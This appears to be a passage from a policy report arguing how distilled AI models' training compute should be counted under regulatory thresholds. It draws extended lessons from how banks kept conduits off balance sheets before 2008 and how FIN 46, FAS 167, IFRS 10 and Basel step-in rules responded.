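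Reinforcement learning has the smallest effect in the table, but leaving it out would still bring the student below 10^25. Its effect would grow if the company used as much compute for it as for pretraining. The student's own training would then come to 9 × 10^24 and its European total to 1.4 × 10^25. Counting only pretraining would miss half of that 9 × 10^24.

How the company grades rollouts also affects how many rollout tokens a compute budget covers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating rollouts, updating the model and running the models that give feedback. If the teacher reads and grades every rollout token, it adds 10^12 operations per token to the 4 × 10^11 for generating the token and training on it. A budget of 10^24 operations would then cover about 700 billion rollout tokens instead of 2.5 trillion.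 Wilhelm recommends that researchers report the division among these three uses as well as the total. A regulator would benefit from the same information, because two students with equal totals could have had very different amounts of practice.

### Whether equal counts mean similar capability

*It's All Training*, a paper from PleIAs, provides the most direct test. It compares three 600-million-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining data. One was trained on the synthetic data, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents collected from the web. Training each model took about the same number of operations. The model trained on synthetic data scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

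The comparison has some weaknesses. The Wikipedia model trained on the same text about 17 times, which is a poor use of compute, and models of this size use far less than 10^25 FLOP. The synthetic data also contained many questions and answers, while the other two models learned that format from a short round of fine-tuning. Even so, format alone does not easily explain a gap of that size at equal compute.

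Counting the operations used to generate the data would make the three totals unequal, which would be some improvement. But that number depends on the teacher's size and how much text it writes, not on how good the text is. A weak teacher with 500 billion parameters would add as much to the hypothetical student's count as a strong teacher of the same size that wrote the same amount of text.

Equal counts from different years are even harder to compare. In a later article, Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, although it warns that the data are limited. If so, the student's 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would achieve more in 2026 than in 2024.

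Risk can also change when neither the count nor general capability does. Before building Thomson, its developers made Snowdon, a version of Qwen with different values. This took only 5.1 × 10^20 operations, about a thousandth of what Thomson took and too few for any plausible counting rule to register. According to Chen and colleagues, the average score across all benchmarks barely changed, from 73.0 to 73.6. The score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, while the score in adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke unsafe answers, fell from 95.9 to 78.8.

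Counting the teacher's training makes the hypothetical student's total too high. The total becomes 2.1 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the teacher's own, although the student has a tenth of the parameters and is probably weaker. Counting only the student's training gives a total of 5.5 × 10^24 operations, which is probably too low because it treats the student as equal to a model trained with the same compute and no teacher.

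A better estimate would be the compute needed to train an equally capable model without a teacher. If the 60% saving that Pistillo and Villalobos reported for the best distilled language models applied here, the student would match an ordinary model trained with about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The European count of 1.05 × 10^25 is fairly close to this estimate only because of the teacher's size and the number of tokens in this example. If the company discarded nine tokens out of ten, the count would be four times the estimate, and if it published the data, the count would be less than half of it.

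## How banks kept conduits off their balance sheets before 2008

Before 2008, many large banks left their conduits out of the total that determined their capital requirements, even though they had promised to step in if the conduits could not repay their debts.

### Balance sheets, capital and conduits

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given date. A bank owns mainly loans and securities, and it owes money mainly to depositors and other lenders. The difference between what it owns and what it owes is the owners' stake, called equity. A bank with $100 of loans and $92 of debts has $8 of equity, so it can lose $8 on the loans before it owes more than it owns.

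A capital requirement sets a minimum for this cushion. Under international rules agreed in 1988, the minimum was 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. An ordinary corporate loan had a weight of 100%, so $100 of such loans required $8 of capital. By 2004, US regulators had given asset-backed securities with the top credit rating, AAA, a weight of 20%, which cut the requirement to $1.60 for $100 of these securities. US banks also had to pass a simpler leverage test, which compared their capital with their total assets without weighting the assets by risk.

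A conduit raises the money to buy its assets by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. The bank that sets up the conduit is called its sponsor. According to *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), conduits typically bought assets that matured in three to five years and paid for them with paper that matured within 30 days. As each batch of paper fell due, the conduit sold new paper to repay it. Almost every sponsor promised to provide the money if investors stopped buying, because the main buyers were money market funds, which want very safe investments.

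*Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* (2007), a guidance paper for accountants, describes how a company that wanted cash sold its customers' unpaid bills to a conduit at a discount. The sponsoring bank earned fees for arranging this and avoided the higher capital charge on a loan of its own. The discount absorbed the first losses if some customers did not pay, and a highly rated bank, often the sponsor, covered further losses up to a set amount.

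### Moving $100 of loans into a conduit

Suppose a bank sells $100 of corporate loans to its conduit, which pays with money raised by selling commercial paper. The bank also makes a liquidity promise to buy the loans back at full price, or lend the conduit $100 against them, if the conduit cannot sell new paper. In principle the promise covers only a shortage of cash, because the bank does not have to pay for loans that are already in default.

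The bank's capital requirement depended on the kind of promise and how long it lasted. The table applies the US rules in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (Federal Register, 2004), and assumes that the conduit's assets stay out of the bank's risk-weighted total.

| Where the loans are, and what the bank has promised | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On the bank's own balance sheet | $8.00 |
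| In a conduit, with a promise to cover all losses | $8.00 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity promise of more than a year | $4.00 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity promise of a year or less, before 30 September 2004 | $0 |
| The same, from 30 September 2004 | $0.80 |
| The same, plus a promise to cover up to $10 of losses | $1.52 |

Regulators used a conversion factor to turn each promise into an equivalent loan amount. From September 2004, the factor for a short-term liquidity promise was 10%, so a $100 promise counted as a $10 loan and required 80 cents of capital. In the last row, the bank holds full capital against the $10 of losses it has agreed to cover (80 cents) and a tenth of the usual capital against the other $90 (72 cents).

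Suppose the loans lose a tenth of their value but are not yet in default, and investors refuse to buy new paper. The bank pays $100 for loans worth $90 and loses $10. It would have lost the same amount if it had kept the loans, but it would then have had at least $8 of capital against the loss.

### The 3% convention and Enron

Accountants normally decided whether to consolidate two companies by checking whether one owned most of the other's voting shares. The founding documents of a special-purpose entity, such as a conduit, fix most of its activities in advance, so voting shares mattered less. A separate convention developed for these entities, largely from deals in which one bought a building or equipment and leased it to a single company.

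*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for the board of the energy company Enron, describes two conditions that a vehicle had to meet, by convention, to stay off a company's balance sheet. An independent owner had to control the vehicle and keep a substantial investment at risk in it. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, took 3% of the vehicle's total capital as the minimum investment, though they thought some vehicles needed more. With $3 from an outsider, a company could therefore keep $100 of assets off its balance sheet, even if it guaranteed much of the vehicle's debt.

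Enron failed to meet even this standard. In 1997 it wanted to buy a pension fund's share of a joint investment partnership without consolidating the partnership. An Enron employee, Michael Kopper, set up a vehicle called Chewco to buy the share for $383 million. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity. Kopper invested $125,000, and the rest came from Barclays Bank under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues found that Chewco was at least $6.6 million short of the required amount.

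In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts from 1997 onward to include Chewco and the partnership. This added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later, after a series of such announcements destroyed investors' trust.

The shortfall broke the rule, but the rule was also weak, because Enron could have legitimately kept the same debt off its balance sheet if an independent owner had controlled Chewco and invested $11.5 million in genuine equity.

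### FIN 46 and the majority of expected losses

In January 2003, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, replaced the 3% convention with Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46). The new rule required a company to look at who bore a vehicle's risks. FASB revised it that December as FIN 46(R).

The first step was to check whether the vehicle had enough equity to finance itself without outside support. The accountant Ratcliffe gives 10% of the value of its assets as a general guide, though a vehicle with more than 10% could still fail the test. A vehicle was a "variable interest entity" if it had too little equity, or if its shareholders lacked real control or did not bear its gains and losses. Conduits generally qualified because their equity was tiny.

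The next step was to find the vehicle's "primary beneficiary", which had to consolidate it. This was the party that bore most of the vehicle's expected losses or, if no party did, the one due most of its expected returns. If no party had a majority of either, nobody consolidated the vehicle, as Asset Securitization Report's *VIEs and CDOs* explains.

A bank could avoid consolidating a conduit if it found somebody else to bear most of the expected losses. Sponsors had at first seemed unable to avoid consolidation, because they guaranteed their conduits and collected most of the profit as fees. In 2003, the magazine CFO put conduit assets at about $20 billion for JP Morgan Chase, $39.5 billion for Bank One and $55 billion for Citigroup.

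### Selling the expected losses

Expected loss is the average of possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. A disaster that has a very low probability in a bank's model can therefore add little to the expected loss, even if the loss from the disaster would be large.

Suppose a conduit holds $100 of loans. The bank's model gives a one-in-five chance of losing 20 cents and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10. The small loss contributes 4 cents to the average and the large one only a tenth of a cent:

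average loss = (1/5 × $0.20) + (1/10,000 × $10) = $0.041

The bank sells an outside investor a note that absorbs the first 20 cents of any loss. The investor now bears about 98% of the average loss and has to consolidate the whole $100. If the disaster happens, however, the investor loses 20 cents and the bank loses $9.80. (FIN 46 measured losses as shortfalls from the average outcome, which changes these figures slightly but not the result.)

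Banks called these instruments expected-loss notes or first-loss notes. CFO describes how Mellon Financial sized one for a conduit with $1.2 billion of assets. The conduit had not come close to a loss in 12 years, but the accountants would not accept an expected loss of zero. Mellon's staff assumed that every asset whose rating fell would default, then simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and losses. The result was less than 0.1% of the assets, or under $1.2 million.

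The notes were cheap for the banks. In one example from the same article, a conduit has expected losses of 0.2% and pays investors 25% on the note, which adds 0.05% a year to the cost of funding. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding full capital would have cost about 0.4%. The buyers included hedge funds, which could put a conduit on their balance sheets without having to meet a bank's capital requirement.

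At least 13 banks restructured their conduits to avoid consolidation, according to research that Acharya and colleagues cite. Citibank restructured two large conduits and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. By 2004, Bank of America managed $45.4 billion of unconsolidated conduits and $7.7 billion of consolidated ones. Some banks also considered merging their conduits into a joint venture so that none would bear a majority of the losses. Many sponsors still relied on expected-loss notes in June 2009, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq (2009), shortly before a new rule abolished the expected-loss test.

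The result of the test depended heavily on the probability of a disaster, which nobody could measure well. If the chance of losing $10 in the example were one in 100, the average loss would be 14 cents and the note would absorb only 30% of it. The bank would then have to consolidate the conduit, although neither the loans nor the contracts had changed.

This became a practical problem in 2007. *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits*, dated that October, warned banks not to dismiss the recent turmoil as a freak event. When a conduit bought new kinds of assets or changed its contracts, the sponsor had to recalculate the expected losses using the market's current view of the risk, even if the sponsor thought that view was wrong. A bank could therefore have to consolidate a conduit just as the conduit's assets were losing value.

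### Qualifying special-purpose entities

A different exemption applied to vehicles that did almost nothing except hold assets and pass on the payments from them. Under FASB's Statement No. 140 (FAS 140), a company that sold assets to a "qualifying special-purpose entity" did not consolidate it, even if the seller kept all of the vehicle's equity. FIN 46 left the exemption in place, so these vehicles needed neither a 3% outside investor nor an expected-loss note.

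In return, FAS 140 tightly limited what the vehicle could do. The reasoning was that a vehicle with no real decisions to make was not under anyone's control. Banks used the exemption widely when they turned mortgages and credit card debts into securities. A typical conduit did not qualify, because it kept buying new assets and its sponsor chose which ones to accept.

The exemption did not depend on risk, which was the main consideration under FIN 46. A bank could keep the part of a mortgage pool most exposed to losses and still leave the whole pool off its balance sheet, as long as the vehicle was passive enough.

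### The separate capital rules

Bank regulators could set capital requirements without following the accounts. They had long distinguished between two kinds of promise that a bank could make to a conduit. A credit guarantee covered losses on the conduit's assets, so the bank had to hold as much capital as if it owned them. A liquidity promise supposedly covered only a shortage of cash, and the bank did not have to hold any capital against it if it ran for a year or less.

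Banks learned to write liquidity promises that also covered nearly all the losses. The promise lapsed once the assets were in default, but the contracts defined default by a measure that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Investors had usually lent for a month or less, so they could demand their money back long before the assets met that definition.

In July 2004, the four US banking regulators acknowledged part of the problem in a Federal Register notice. A conduit might use a bank's promise to sell it assets at the first sign of trouble, so even a short promise carried credit risk. The regulators had proposed a conversion factor of 20%. Seven of the 13 commenters said this was too high because past losses had been low, and one warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The regulators settled on 10%, which they thought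 was closer to the capital that banks' internal calculations assigned to these promises. Low past losses were weak evidence because they revealed little about what would happen if investors abandoned many conduits at once.

The rule also limited what could count as a liquidity promise. From September 2005, a promise generally counted in full if it could require the bank to buy loans at least 90 days overdue or securities whose rating had fallen below investment grade. The regulators had first proposed a 60-day limit. Neither limit did much to protect a bank from investors who could pull out within a month.

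The same rule let banks that had to consolidate conduits under FIN 46 permanently leave the conduits' assets out of their risk-weighted total and hold capital only against their own promises. The regulators reasoned, correctly, that a sponsor's risk was usually limited to those promises, but the promises often covered all of the conduit's assets.

The capital rule let a bank exclude a conduit's assets from its risk-weighted total whether or not it consolidated the conduit. Regulators refused to make the same exception for the leverage test, which they intended as a simple check based on the published accounts. Only an unconsolidated conduit stayed out of that test, so expected-loss notes remained useful after 2004 as a way to avoid consolidation.

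### Who bore the losses

Defenders of conduits argued that conduits spread credit risk from banks to outside investors. Acharya and colleagues tested this claim with credit-rating reports on conduits from 2001 to 2009, the accounts of 126 large American and European banks, and records of more than 777,000 sales of commercial paper.

Outstanding conduit paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the value of outstanding US Treasury bills. Commercial banks sponsored about 74% of it. The study identifies four kinds of guarantee, listed here from strongest to weakest.

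| Guarantee | When the sponsor had to pay | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share of July 2007 paper in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | Unless the assets were already in default | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but only part of the vehicle's debt had this protection | 7% | 16.6% |

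The run began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the main US interbank rate. By December, outstanding paper had fallen to $833 billion.

Investors with credit or liquidity guarantees were repaid in full, and only 2.5% of all the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 went into default. The sponsors therefore bore most of the losses on the assets. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion. These estimates are rough because few banks published their conduits' actual loss rates, so the calculation assumes losses of 5 to 15% on the assets. The repayment records are much firmer evidence, and they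 show that liquidity guarantees protected investors as well as credit guarantees did, while requiring banks to hold at most a tenth as much capital.

The study also examines whether banks set up conduits to save capital. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. A one-standard-deviation increase in that ratio was associated with a decrease in such paper of about 40% of its average level. There was no similar relationship for credit guarantees, which protected investors in much the same way but saved no capital. This difference makes it harder to argue that banks with little equity preferred conduits for some other reason.

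Differences between countries also suggest that capital rules influenced whether banks sponsored conduits. Most European regulators kept conduits out of capital calculations even after new accounting standards required banks to consolidate them. Spain and Portugal required full capital against them, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

Conduits were barely profitable even with the capital saving. Two banks that published figures earned about 0.1% a year on the amounts they had promised. Acharya and colleagues estimate the annual cost of full capital by multiplying the 8% requirement by the extra 5% return that shareholders expect:

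cost of capital = 8% × 5% = 0.4%

A conduit that earned 0.1% would therefore have lost 0.3% a year. But this calculation assumes a risk weight of 100%, and many conduits held AAA-rated securities. At a weight of 20%, full capital would have cost only 0.08%, leaving the conduit a profit of 0.02%. The argument that full capital would have stopped banks from setting up conduits is strongest for those that held ordinary loans and unpaid bills.

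For the 30 largest bank sponsors, an 8% capital requirement would have meant holding $68.9 billion more capital, about 6% of what they had. Some would have needed a much larger increase, including the German bank Sachsen Landesbank, at almost 80%. It was the first to need a bailout, on 17 August 2007, when it could not honour its guarantees. Even the full 8% would not have covered every possible loss.

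### Citigroup's structured investment vehicles

A structured investment vehicle, or SIV, is a type of conduit that sells longer-term notes as well as commercial paper and invests in highly rated securities. It earns the difference between the interest it receives and the interest it pays. Investors in its junior notes take the first losses.

Citigroup ran seven structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which had $87 billion of assets in August 2007. As investors stopped lending, the SIVs sold assets to repay their debts, and by December they had $49 billion left, not counting cash. Citigroup had already committed to buy up to $10 billion of their commercial paper and still held $7.2 billion of it.

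On 13 December, Citigroup promised to support all $58 billion of the SIVs' senior debt and took the vehicles onto its balance sheet. Its press release, *Citi Commits Support Facility for Citi-Advised SIVs* (Citigroup, 2007), explains that two rating agencies were considering downgrades and the SIVs' usual lenders were withdrawing. HSBC and the German bank WestLB had already rescued their own SIVs, according to The New York Sun's *Citigroup To Bail Out Its Seven SIVs*.

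Citigroup emphasised that 97% of the assets had one of the two highest ratings and that it expected to lend the SIVs little or nothing. Junior investors would bear the first losses, but their notes were worth only $2.5 billion, against total assets of $62 billion, including cash. Citigroup estimated that consolidation would lower its main capital ratio by only about 0.16 percentage points, but the bank was already below its own capital targets.

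The same month, Citigroup consolidated about $25 billion of other assets that it had promised to finance if investors stopped buying the commercial paper that funded them, as Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* (2008) describes. Its support for the SIVs, however, went well beyond what it had promised, probably because it thought a default by vehicles it managed would cost it more than supporting them.

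An accounting test based only on contracts would have missed this risk until Citigroup made the new commitment. FASB's rules did take unwritten support into account. According to *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits*, accountants had to consider whether a sponsor had a financial incentive to rescue a vehicle and whether it had done so in similar situations before. But a sponsor that had never faced a run had no such history, and it could sincerely deny that it intended to pay more than its contracts required.

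## How consolidation and capital rules changed after 2008

In June 2009, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) published two standards, FAS 166 and FAS 167, that moved many conduits and similar vehicles onto banks' balance sheets from 2010. US bank regulators changed their capital rules to match. In 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, addressed support that goes beyond what any contract requires, such as Citigroup's rescue of its SIVs.

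### A test of power and exposure

FASB took up the project at the request of investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a group of senior US officials, according to Accounting Today's *FASB Changes Standards on Securitizations and Special-Purpose Entities*. FASB chairman Robert Herz said companies had been stretching the use of off-balance-sheet vehicles at investors' expense, according to Asset Securitization Report's *FASB issues Statements 166 and 167 on securitizations and SPEs*.

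FAS 166 abolished the qualifying special-purpose entity, so being passive no longer exempted a vehicle from consolidation. FASB's *Briefing Document* explains that this applied to existing vehicles as well as new ones. The standard also restricted when a company could treat part of a loan as sold. If a bank sells 90% of a loan but keeps the 10% that absorbs the first losses, it still has to report the whole loan.

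FAS 167 replaced the test based on a majority of expected losses. Under FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), which contains the new text, a company consolidates a variable interest entity if it has both of the following:

- the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that "could potentially be significant" to the vehicle.

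A company can still calculate expected losses, but it does not have to, and the calculation cannot settle the matter alone.

In the earlier example of a $100 conduit, the outside investor had to consolidate because its 20-cent note absorbed most of the average loss. Under FAS 167, if the bank chooses which loans the conduit buys, the bank meets the first condition and the investor fails it. The bank also meets the second condition because it could lose $9.80 in a disaster. The answer should no longer depend on whether the bank models the chance of that disaster as one in 10,000 or one in 100.

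FASB also changed when a company had to repeat the analysis. Under the old rule, a company reconsidered who should consolidate a vehicle only after certain events, such as a change in the contracts or the sale of a stake. FASB found that some companies had not reconsidered even as expected credit losses rose sharply. FAS 167 requires continuous reassessment. *Back on-balance sheet* (2010), a review by the accounting firm Deloitte of the first quarter under the new rules, reports that the company that consolidates a vehicle seldom changes without some event or transaction. Falling asset prices can quickly and greatly change a calculation of expected losses, but they do not usually change who makes the decisions.

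Several provisions make it harder to satisfy the test on paper alone. Companies must ignore any contract term that has no substantive effect on power or exposure. If a company's share of the losses or benefits is much larger than its stated power, accountants should consider whether it has more power than the documents suggest.

### Shared power and decisions fixed in advance

At most one company consolidates a vehicle under FAS 167. If unrelated companies direct different activities, the one that directs the most important activities must consolidate. If they have to agree on every important decision, none of them consolidates. The joint ventures that some banks had considered before 2008 could therefore still stay off every sponsor's balance sheet if the sponsors actually shared those decisions. The sponsors would have to disclose how they concluded that none of them had to consolidate.

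Other vehicles have founding documents that settle almost every decision in advance. FASB counts a company as having power over such a vehicle even if the company can use that power only after a particular event. For example, a pool of mortgages may need little management until borrowers stop paying, when somebody has to decide whether to change the loan terms or seize the house. A bank that makes those decisions and keeps a significant share of the losses has to consolidate the pool.

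Deloitte reports an early debate about whether some vehicles had any such decisions left. It advises accountants to look at the choices made when a vehicle was designed, any rights to buy back its assets or close it, and who gains or loses from it. Designing a vehicle does not by itself give a bank power over it, but a sponsor responsible for making the vehicle work had the opportunity and the incentive to keep that power.

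The international counterpart is IFRS 10, which the International Accounting Standards Board published in 2011 and made mandatory from 2013. Companies in the European Union and many other countries use the board's standards. Grant Thornton's *Under control* (2012), a guide for accountants, divides the definition of control into three elements: power over the vehicle, exposure to returns that vary with its performance, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. Unlike FAS 167, IFRS 10 applies one definition to all companies, whether voting shares or contracts determine who is in charge.

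For "autopilot" vehicles, whose decisions were fixed in advance, the older international guidance had accountants look mainly at who received most of the benefits or bore most of the risks. Under IFRS 10, they look for any remaining decision that can significantly change the returns. One example in the standard is a vehicle that buys customers' unpaid bills and collects the payments. If a bill goes into default, the vehicle automatically passes it to an investor to manage. Routine collection makes little difference to the returns, but managing defaults can change them significantly, so the investor has power over the vehicle even before any bill defaults.

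The IFRS 10 control test works well if someone has kept an important decision about the vehicle. If nobody has, exposure to losses is not enough for control, however large it is. Under the older approach, a company that bore most of the risk would have had to consolidate such a vehicle.

### The amounts that moved in 2010

Deloitte collected figures from the accounts of 40 companies. The table shows the assets of consolidated vehicles at six of the banks and card companies just before and after the new standards took effect, along with the change in each company's total assets.

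| Company | Vehicle assets, 31 December 2009 | Vehicle assets, 31 March 2010 | Change in total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $29.4 billion | $196.9 billion | +$145.6 billion |
| Bank of America | $35.4 billion | $161.5 billion | +$115.4 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase | $24.4 billion | $128.7 billion | +$103.8 billion |
| Capital One | $0.2 billion | $55.5 billion | +$31.1 billion |
| American Express | $10.1 billion | $42.0 billion | +$19.2 billion |
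| Wells Fargo | $5.3 billion | $27.9 billion | −$20.0 billion |

Across the 12 banks and card companies in the sample, combined vehicle assets rose from $115 billion to $686 billion. This increase overstates how much their balance sheets grew. At most of the companies in the table, total assets rose by less than vehicle assets, probably because the companies already reported their own stakes in the vehicles. Both columns also include three months of ordinary business.

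Conduits were only part of the total. Capital One and American Express mainly brought credit card debts they had turned into securities back onto their balance sheets. The largest change was at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that guarantee pools of home loans. The assets of the vehicles they consolidated rose from $161 billion to $4.5 trillion.

Consolidation also reduced some banks' capital directly. A bank that reports loans as its own must set aside money for the losses it expects on them. JPMorgan set aside about $7 billion before tax, mostly for credit card loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *JPMorgan reports results of implementing new accounting rules*. This was the main reason its equity fell by about $4 billion and its main capital ratio by about 0.3 percentage points. Its risk-weighted assets hardly changed, because it was already counting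 its main credit card trust in them.

### The capital rule that followed

US regulators published a final rule in the Federal Register in January 2010 that abolished the 2004 exclusion letting banks leave consolidated conduits out of their risk-weighted assets. Some banks had voluntarily supported their conduits during the crisis, and the regulators accepted that these banks' risk had gone beyond their contractual obligations.

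Suppose a bank has promised short-term liquidity to a conduit holding $100 of ordinary corporate loans. The table shows how much capital the bank needed if its financial year began in January and it chose the slowest transition regulators allowed.

| Period | Share of the loans counted | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | None, only the promise | $0.80 |
| January to June 2010 | None, only the promise | $0.80 |
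| July to December 2010 | Half | $4.00 |
| From January 2011 | All | $8.00 |

Banks could not use the transition for vehicles they had already supported beyond their obligations. The transition also did not apply to the leverage test, which included newly consolidated assets from the first day.

Almost every bank and trade group that commented wanted more time, and most asked for at least three years. One reason they gave was that banks needed time to phase out structures designed for the existing capital treatment. This supports the view that capital savings had influenced how banks set up these vehicles.

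Many commenters also objected to basing capital on accounting control, because capital rules are meant to measure credit risk and a bank may control a vehicle whose losses fall mainly on outside investors. The commenters proposed counting only the bank's contractual exposure, or adjusting the requirement to the likelihood that the bank would support the vehicle. The objection was reasonable in principle, but nobody gave the regulators criteria for identifying vehicles that a bank would abandon in a crisis. The regulators acknowledged that conduits that bought customers' unpaid bills seemed safer than others, but refused to exempt that category because they could not define it tightly enough to stop banks from exploiting it.

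The new rule could require two banks to hold capital against the same assets, for example if one sponsored a vehicle and the other invested in it. The regulators accepted the overlap because each bank faced its own risk of loss.

Bank regulators also gave themselves the power to treat an unconsolidated vehicle as consolidated if a bank had structured a deal to avoid FAS 167 and the bank's capital did not match its actual risk. One commenter asked for standards on when regulators would use this power, but they adopted it as proposed. A bank therefore could not be sure that a vehicle would stay out of its capital calculation, even if FAS 167 did not require the bank to consolidate it.

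### Support that no contract requires

Step-in risk is the risk that a bank will support an unconsolidated vehicle in distress when it has no obligation to, or beyond what it is obliged to provide, usually to protect its own reputation. The Basel Committee published guidelines on this risk in October 2017, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Identification and management of step-in risk* (2017) reported that member countries were expected to implement them by 2020. The current text is in the Basel Committee's *Step-in risk* (2026).

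A bank starts by listing the unconsolidated vehicles that it sponsors, invests in or is otherwise involved with. It can drop those too small to matter, but it must assess similar vehicles together, since trouble at one can spread to the rest. It can also drop a vehicle if a law, and not just a contract, clearly forbids the bank from supporting it.

The bank then checks the remaining vehicles against 11 indicators, several of which fit Citigroup's SIVs. One is whether the vehicle pays for long-term assets with short-term debt, which makes a run more likely. Another is whether banks have rescued vehicles of the same type before. Others are whether the vehicle carries the bank's name and whether investors accept a lower return than the assets' risks would justify, which may mean they expect a rescue. For autopilot vehicles, one indicator is whether the bank has most of the risks or benefits.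 With this indicator, the committee partly returned to the approach that accountants had abandoned.

If the risk is significant, the bank or its supervisor can choose from several responses. The strongest is to include the vehicle in the bank's regulatory accounts. A milder one applies a conversion factor, much as the older rules did for liquidity promises:

added exposure = (vehicle's assets − exposures that already require capital) × conversion factor

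Citigroup's SIVs had $62 billion of assets, and the bank had a $10 billion commitment to buy their commercial paper. If that commitment already required capital and a supervisor applied a factor of 50% to the remaining $52 billion, Citigroup's exposure would have risen by $26 billion. The bank would have needed about $0.4 billion more capital at a risk weight of 20%, or about $2.1 billion more at 100%.

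None of these responses is automatic. The bank assesses its own risk, chooses how to estimate the possible cost and reports to its supervisor, who can challenge the result. The committee wanted this flexibility because the risk varies widely between vehicles, but the approach relies on banks to report a risk that could raise their capital requirements.

The other responses have drawbacks too. Publishing a list of vehicles that a bank might rescue could persuade investors that the bank will rescue them. Imposing a punitive capital charge after a rescue might deter banks from stepping in, but the charge would fall on a bank already under strain.

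### Evidence on the new tests

The 2010 figures show that the standards moved a large volume of assets, but not that they made banks safer. Banks had warned that lending would shrink or move to foreign and less regulated competitors. Regulators replied that the banks had not provided adequate evidence, and that the largest banks' capital would remain well above the minimum. The size of the conduit market is a poor guide to who was right, because the run of 2007 had shrunk it before any of these rules changed.

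Companies seem to have looked for ways around the power test early on. SEC staff warned several times that they would scrutinise deals that seemed meant to deconsolidate a vehicle. Deloitte saw several cases in which a company that bore most of a vehicle's risks first concluded that it had no power over it, then changed its mind after further analysis. These cases suggest that the provision on disproportionate exposure was useful, but they also show that a company could reach opposite conclusions from the same contracts.

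The power test can also remove assets from a balance sheet. The investment company KKR Financial reported $2 billion of consolidated vehicle assets in December 2009 and an immaterial amount three months later. Deloitte does not give the reason for the drop, but the new test no longer required a company to consolidate a vehicle it did not direct, even if it bore most of the vehicle's expected losses.

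FAS 167 also covered vehicles that FASB had not meant to target. It would have required many asset managers to consolidate the funds they ran for clients, which most accountants and investors thought would not provide useful information, according to PwC's *New consolidation Standard* (2014). FASB responded in February 2010 by letting many funds stay under the old test.

It gave no such relief to managers of vehicles that turn corporate loans into securities. At Invesco, an asset manager, consolidated vehicle assets rose in three months from $72 million to $5.9 billion, about 35% of its total assets. Many of these managers owned none of the securities their vehicles had issued. Some had to report a gain in their own equity, though the gain belonged economically to the vehicles' investors, until the SEC's staff let them show it separately.

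The word "significant" also caused trouble, because companies wanted a percentage and FASB had deliberately not given one. A fixed percentage would make accounts more consistent, but banks would also know exactly how much exposure they could keep, as they had under the 3% convention and the expected-loss test. Deloitte found that companies gradually relied less on numerical cut-offs and more on the nature of their involvement.

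FASB revised the rules again in *ASU 2015-02* (2015), which kept both parts of the test and brought the exempted funds under an approach similar to FAS 167. Deloitte warned in *FASB considers final amendments to its consolidation model* that a manager with an ordinary 20% stake in a fund might now have to consolidate all of it.

The International Accounting Standards Board reviewed IFRS 10, asking companies and auditors how well they could identify the activities that matter, and concluded in 2022 that the standard was working as intended. This is modest evidence that the standard works, because the board was judging its own work and no run on the scale of 2007 had shown which vehicles banks would rescue.

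## Counting compute and consolidating banks compared

Capital requirements and compute thresholds both depend on a total, and the company that calculates it usually wants it to be small. Accountants and bank regulators have spent decades deciding when one company must count what another holds, so their experience can help decide when a student model's count should include its teacher's compute.

### Published comparisons

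The closest published comparison is by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would apply AI laws to companies instead of models, for example to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. One objection is that a company could divide its spending among several legal entities so that none exceeds the limit. They reply that courts can already look past a sham company to its owners, that bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and that banking law has tests for common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

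This reply works when a corporate group splits one project among its subsidiaries, which California's law may allow, but not when a company buys a teacher model's outputs from an unrelated company, because the two have no common owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that a law aimed at big spenders would miss dangerous models from smaller developers, and say they don't have a very good answer to this problem.

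Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six parts of Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis, to the AI systems that companies use internally. The counterpart to risk-weighted assets is:

compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2, would score 10^25. The formula includes training compute, so it still requires a rule for counting it.

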